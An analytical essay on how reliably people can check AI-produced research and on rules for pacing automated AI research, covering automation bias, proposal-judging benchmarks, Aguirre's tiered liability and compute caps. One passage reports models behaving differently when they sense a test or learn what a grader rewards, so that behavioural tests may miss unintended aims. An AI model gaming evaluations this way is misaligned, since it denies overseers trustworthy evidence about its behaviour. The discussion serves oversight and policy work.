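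People check AI-designed molecules mostly through laboratory tests, and their own judgement contributes little. In 2025 Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and for half of the targets at least one antibody attached as intended. No expert could have identified the successful antibodies by reading their sequences. An antibody that attaches to its target may still fail to treat a disease, and about nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. The person's role is largely to decide whether to pay for the next test, which protects people only if the molecule is safe to make.

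### Judging research proposals

People have to rely on judgement to assess research proposals, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced researchers agree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and researchers scored each from 1 to 5. Four people judged each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the same winner in 77% of them. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, did so in 60%.

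The 77% figure overstates how well people judge proposals, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which the judges were confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Before the discussion, estimated agreement was 53%, close to chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised it to 68%. Some disagreements were substantive, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a laboratory that spent longer might do better. But even experts who agree can be wrong about which research is promising, and the study couldn't test this because nobody carried out the proposals.

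*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes a little closer to real outcomes. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. Experts who reviewed proposals and real papers without knowing which were which rated the AI proposals furthest behind on expected chance of success and closest on presentation. Busy reviewers could therefore overrate the AI proposals, since presentation is the quickest thing to judge.

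A laboratory could ask a second AI system to help check proposals, but today's models tend to approve too many. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested models on 327 proposals labelled by experts. Under ordinary instructions, the models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals. Telling them to be harsher cut this to about 15%, but their overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must also have rejected many more of the sound ones.

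The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists research advice among the tasks that lack a single verifiable answer, and wants better ways to measure how well models do such work. Strategic plans are even harder to evaluate, because a company or government usually tries only one, in circumstances that will not recur, whereas a research proposal may produce a result within months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from political experts over about two decades and found that simple statistical rules predicted better than the experts did. An expert who evaluates an AI's ten-year plan makes the same kind of forecast about each step.

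### Automation bias

Even when people are able to check an answer, they may not use that ability once a machine has offered one. This is automation bias, and it is distinct from the habit of approving requests without reading them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

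| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists were doing work they had trained for and could see the image themselves. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists knew they were in a study, so their error rates in a clinic may differ.

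A human check can also make good answers worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate. As AI systems improve, overruling them will more often be a mistake, so people will have good reason to defer. A human veto can still be useful because rejecting one disastrous answer can outweigh many small losses in accuracy, but the reader has to recognise that answer after seeing a long run of correct ones.

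Making people decide before they see the machine's answer reduces the bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people followed wrong advice less often with steps like this than with explanations, although participants liked the most effective versions least. Deciding first is a good remedy when people read mammograms, but it is of little use when they consult a solver for answers they could not have produced themselves.

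### Where changes to AI training fall

Improvements to AI training span most of this range. The easiest to check is code that does the same calculation faster, like AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication. Engineers can compare its output with the old version's and measure the time saved. Checking a method meant to improve predictions takes more work and is closer to testing a molecule than to checking a proof. Someone has to train a model with the method, test it on questions the solver has never seen, and find out whether the gain holds in a larger model.

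Changes to the training data or to what training rewards are even harder to check, because they can alter behaviour that nobody thought to measure. When Anthropic's automated researchers reduced bad behaviour in small models, the models also became worse at following instructions, and people knew this only because they had tested for it. Choosing what to research next requires judging proposals, and the researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed on such judgements before talking to each other.

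A human reviewer can therefore check whether a change makes training cheaper or raises a well-protected score. Human review is a weak check on the change's other effects on the model, and weakest on whether the new model has aims that its developers did not intend. Tests of behaviour may not reveal such aims. When Højmark and colleagues only described a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and a reviewer who saw only those results might well have approved it.

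## What a rule should restrict: autonomy, breadth or use in AI research

If human reviewers can't reliably tell what a change in training will do to a model, a government or company might restrict the AI systems themselves. It could limit systems that act on their own, single out those that are also broad and highly capable, or limit the use of AI to develop more AI. Each rule covers different systems, as three examples show:

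- A protein predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and returns its likely shape.
- A solver takes slow training code from an engineer and returns a faster version, which the engineer tests and installs. It uses a general language model.
- A research agent uses the same language model in a loop. It chooses training experiments, runs them and plans the next ones for days at a time.

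A law requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes would stop the research agent from working alone but leave the other two systems untouched. Such a law fits Bengio and colleagues' view that the safest AI is strictly non-agentic. But it would also stop self-driving cars, which do nothing to speed up AI research, while the solver could keep making each new model cheaper to train. As Drexler argued, research feedback doesn't need an agent, so a limit on autonomy would slow it but not prevent it.

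### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more selective rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, where "intelligence" means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems that lack at least one of the three. This category is wider than Karnofsky's and includes self-driving cars.

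Under Aguirre's plan, developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. They could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by convincing an approved auditor that the system was weak, narrow or passive. (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as preferring to apportion responsibility by fault and add regulation.) Licensing would also depend on the number of properties. A system with two would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release. For a system with all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began.

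AlphaFold is Aguirre's example of a system that is highly intelligent but not general, so it would face few requirements. He would make exceptions for systems with expertise in especially risky subjects, such as virology. The solver is general and expert, which puts it at least in the middle tier. The research agent has all three properties and belongs in the top tier.

However, a company could train an agent to be excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. The agent would escape strict liability because it lacks generality, although few systems could do more to speed up AI development. Aguirre's suggested ban on systems that can improve themselves autonomously partly covers this case, but it might not apply to an agent that trains a separate successor. This gap is mostly hypothetical so far, because the research agents that have done well use general models.

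### Pacing automated AI research

The third approach restricts what people use AI for. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond what anyone can understand or control. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and Clark of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

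The statement asks for tools for slowing down but doesn't propose a limit. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zhao added in a personal comment that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Bengio had joined Geoffrey Hinton and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in urging governments to act on automated AI research. Bengio's own predictor is partly meant to be used for such research.

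*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a more definite proposal, listing speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

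The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

The delay would be even shorter than 12 weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. If that held for all research, two weeks with the older model would achieve as much as eight days with the newer one, so each wait would set research back about six days. The main benefit of waiting is probably that people have time to test a model before relying on it.

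This is how the three rules would apply to the examples, assuming that the solver and the agent use a new frontier model:

| Rule | Protein predictor | Solver for training code | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Allowed | Allowed | Can't work alone |
| Requirements rise with autonomy, generality and intelligence | Few requirements | Middle or top tier, depending on how easily someone could make it act alone | Top tier, or middle if it is narrow |
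| New frontier models wait before doing AI research | Allowed | Stopped during the wait | Stopped during the wait |

Only the third rule applies equally to the solver and the agent, which makes sense if the concern is research feedback. The other two rules also address other dangers, such as an agent doing harm in the outside world.

### What a short script can change

Suppose the engineer writes a script that prompts the solver for faster code, times the result and repeats until the gains stop. The solver and the script together are an agent, although nobody has changed the model. A regulator who licensed models under the autonomy rule would not notice the change. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to look at how people used each model.

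Aguirre tries to avoid this problem by counting a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks without significant human oversight. The solver would then be in the top tier before anyone wrote the script. But so would almost any capable general chatbot, leaving few of the general, expert and passive systems he wants to encourage. He acknowledges that such a system may be hard to build. He suggests, among other options, an oracle that avoids questions about what to do, but that wouldn't help here, since the engineer only asks for code.

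The ease of making a model act alone also changes over time. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, which was reasonable because early scaffolds such as AutoGPT worked badly. A regulator could test every model in a standard scaffold, but the result would be reliable only until someone wrote a better one.

A script can also make an agent look more like a tool. If the script asks for approval before each experiment, a company could say that a person oversees every action. But Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, so the law would need to define significant oversight.

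A script makes no difference under the rule on AI research, since the solver contributes to AI development either way. But changing the agent's goal could make a difference. Anthropic's automated researchers trained small models to be less sycophantic, and someone could set similar agents to raise programming scores by giving them a new goal and new tests. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would exempt narrow safety work from a limit on the computing that companies spend on improving capabilities. That exemption would give companies a reason to call as much of their research as possible safety work.

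Westover and Sheffield expect companies to try this, so they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also accept that removing the safety exemption would make the rule easier to apply. Work that needs little computing barely counts under their definition. This is a sensible way to keep the rule simple, but the rule could miss the solver, which might need less computing to suggest a better training method than a laboratory needs to test that method.

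### What Kaplan's essay means for limits on computing

A government could avoid many of these definitions by limiting computing power, which is easier to measure. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and another of 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The caps would back up his other rules and prevent runaway superintelligence. AlphaFold would fall far below the training cap because it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4.

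Kaplan's December 2026 essay for Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the training cap look much less effective. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. On the same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

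That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap. He would also exempt small models from strict liability, with a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If a government set it exactly ten times lower, most of the year's Claude models could qualify for the exemption if only the computing for their training runs were counted. Aguirre's method would give them higher totals, because it also counts the computing used to produce any training data that came from other models. Even so, a government that wanted to restrict these models would probably need much lower limits than those he suggested in 2025.

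Regulators would also have to keep lowering the caps on computation. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in two and a half years. He expects regulators to adjust the cap, but warns that faster chips would bring smaller and smaller clusters, perhaps even single processors, under the rules.

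His accounting also makes a model's legality depend on whether a person changed the training method. Suppose a solver that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train writes a new training method, and a script uses it to train a model with another 5 × 10²⁶. Read literally, Aguirre's definition adds the two figures together, which puts the new model over the cap. If an engineer makes a significant change to the method first, the solver's computing no longer counts, and the model is well under the cap. Companies would have a reason to keep people involved, but also to call small edits significant.

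Kaplan's finding is less of a problem for limits on a laboratory's total research computing. He also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover and test better algorithms. Westover and Sheffield's approach limits this computing directly, even when each experiment is small.

According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, limiting algorithms alone would probably fail because many past algorithmic improvements help more when developers have more computing power. A limit on new training code would also miss improvements in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.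 The balance may differ in much larger models.

Pachocki suggested that companies instead agree on levels of pretraining loss and not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would restrict gains from better algorithms and data as well as from extra computing. But a company could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better ways to train, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply. A limit on loss could therefore let much of the feedback loop in AI research continue.

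### Could anyone enforce these rules?

Limits on computing have an advantage here because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Aguirre wants them to build in security features that stop large clusters from running without regularly renewed permission. Counting operations alone would not show whether a cluster was predicting proteins or testing a new language model. A rule about AI research would therefore also need proof of what the chips were running, or inspectors inside the companies.

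Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures for outsiders to track: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR's October assessment shows a weakness in this arrangement, because Anthropic's redactions left outsiders little evidence to check. Anthropic told METR that it intended the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern. METR's staff had still seen the evidence, so secrecy need not prevent enforcement if inspectors have the power to act on what they find.

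Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Dario Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and supports coordination with China alongside export controls. A national rule could still give people some extra time, but not enough if Lifland is right about how much they need.

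### What people would give up

Aguirre admits that closing off the most powerful systems would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people can build them later, once they know how to do so safely, and that nearly everyone will still benefit. That is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help people who are ill now. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

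Aguirre also argues that tools can provide most of the benefits, since the world already has biologists and chemists who could use them. AlphaFold, for example, helps scientists without running a laboratory. The argument is less convincing for work that requires thousands of attempts, where an agent can save people weeks.

Of the three rules, a limit on AI research would take the least away from people outside the AI industry. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and medical agents could all continue, though later models might arrive more slowly and cost more to run. The hardest case is the solver, because faster training code is easy to check and saves energy but also contributes to research feedback. A rule could allow code that does the same calculation faster but restrict AI-designed changes to training methods, data and rewards, which are harder to check. AlphaEvolve's speed-up shortened Gemini's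 training by only 1%, so this exemption would barely weaken the rule for now. Regulators would need to reconsider it if solvers found much larger savings.
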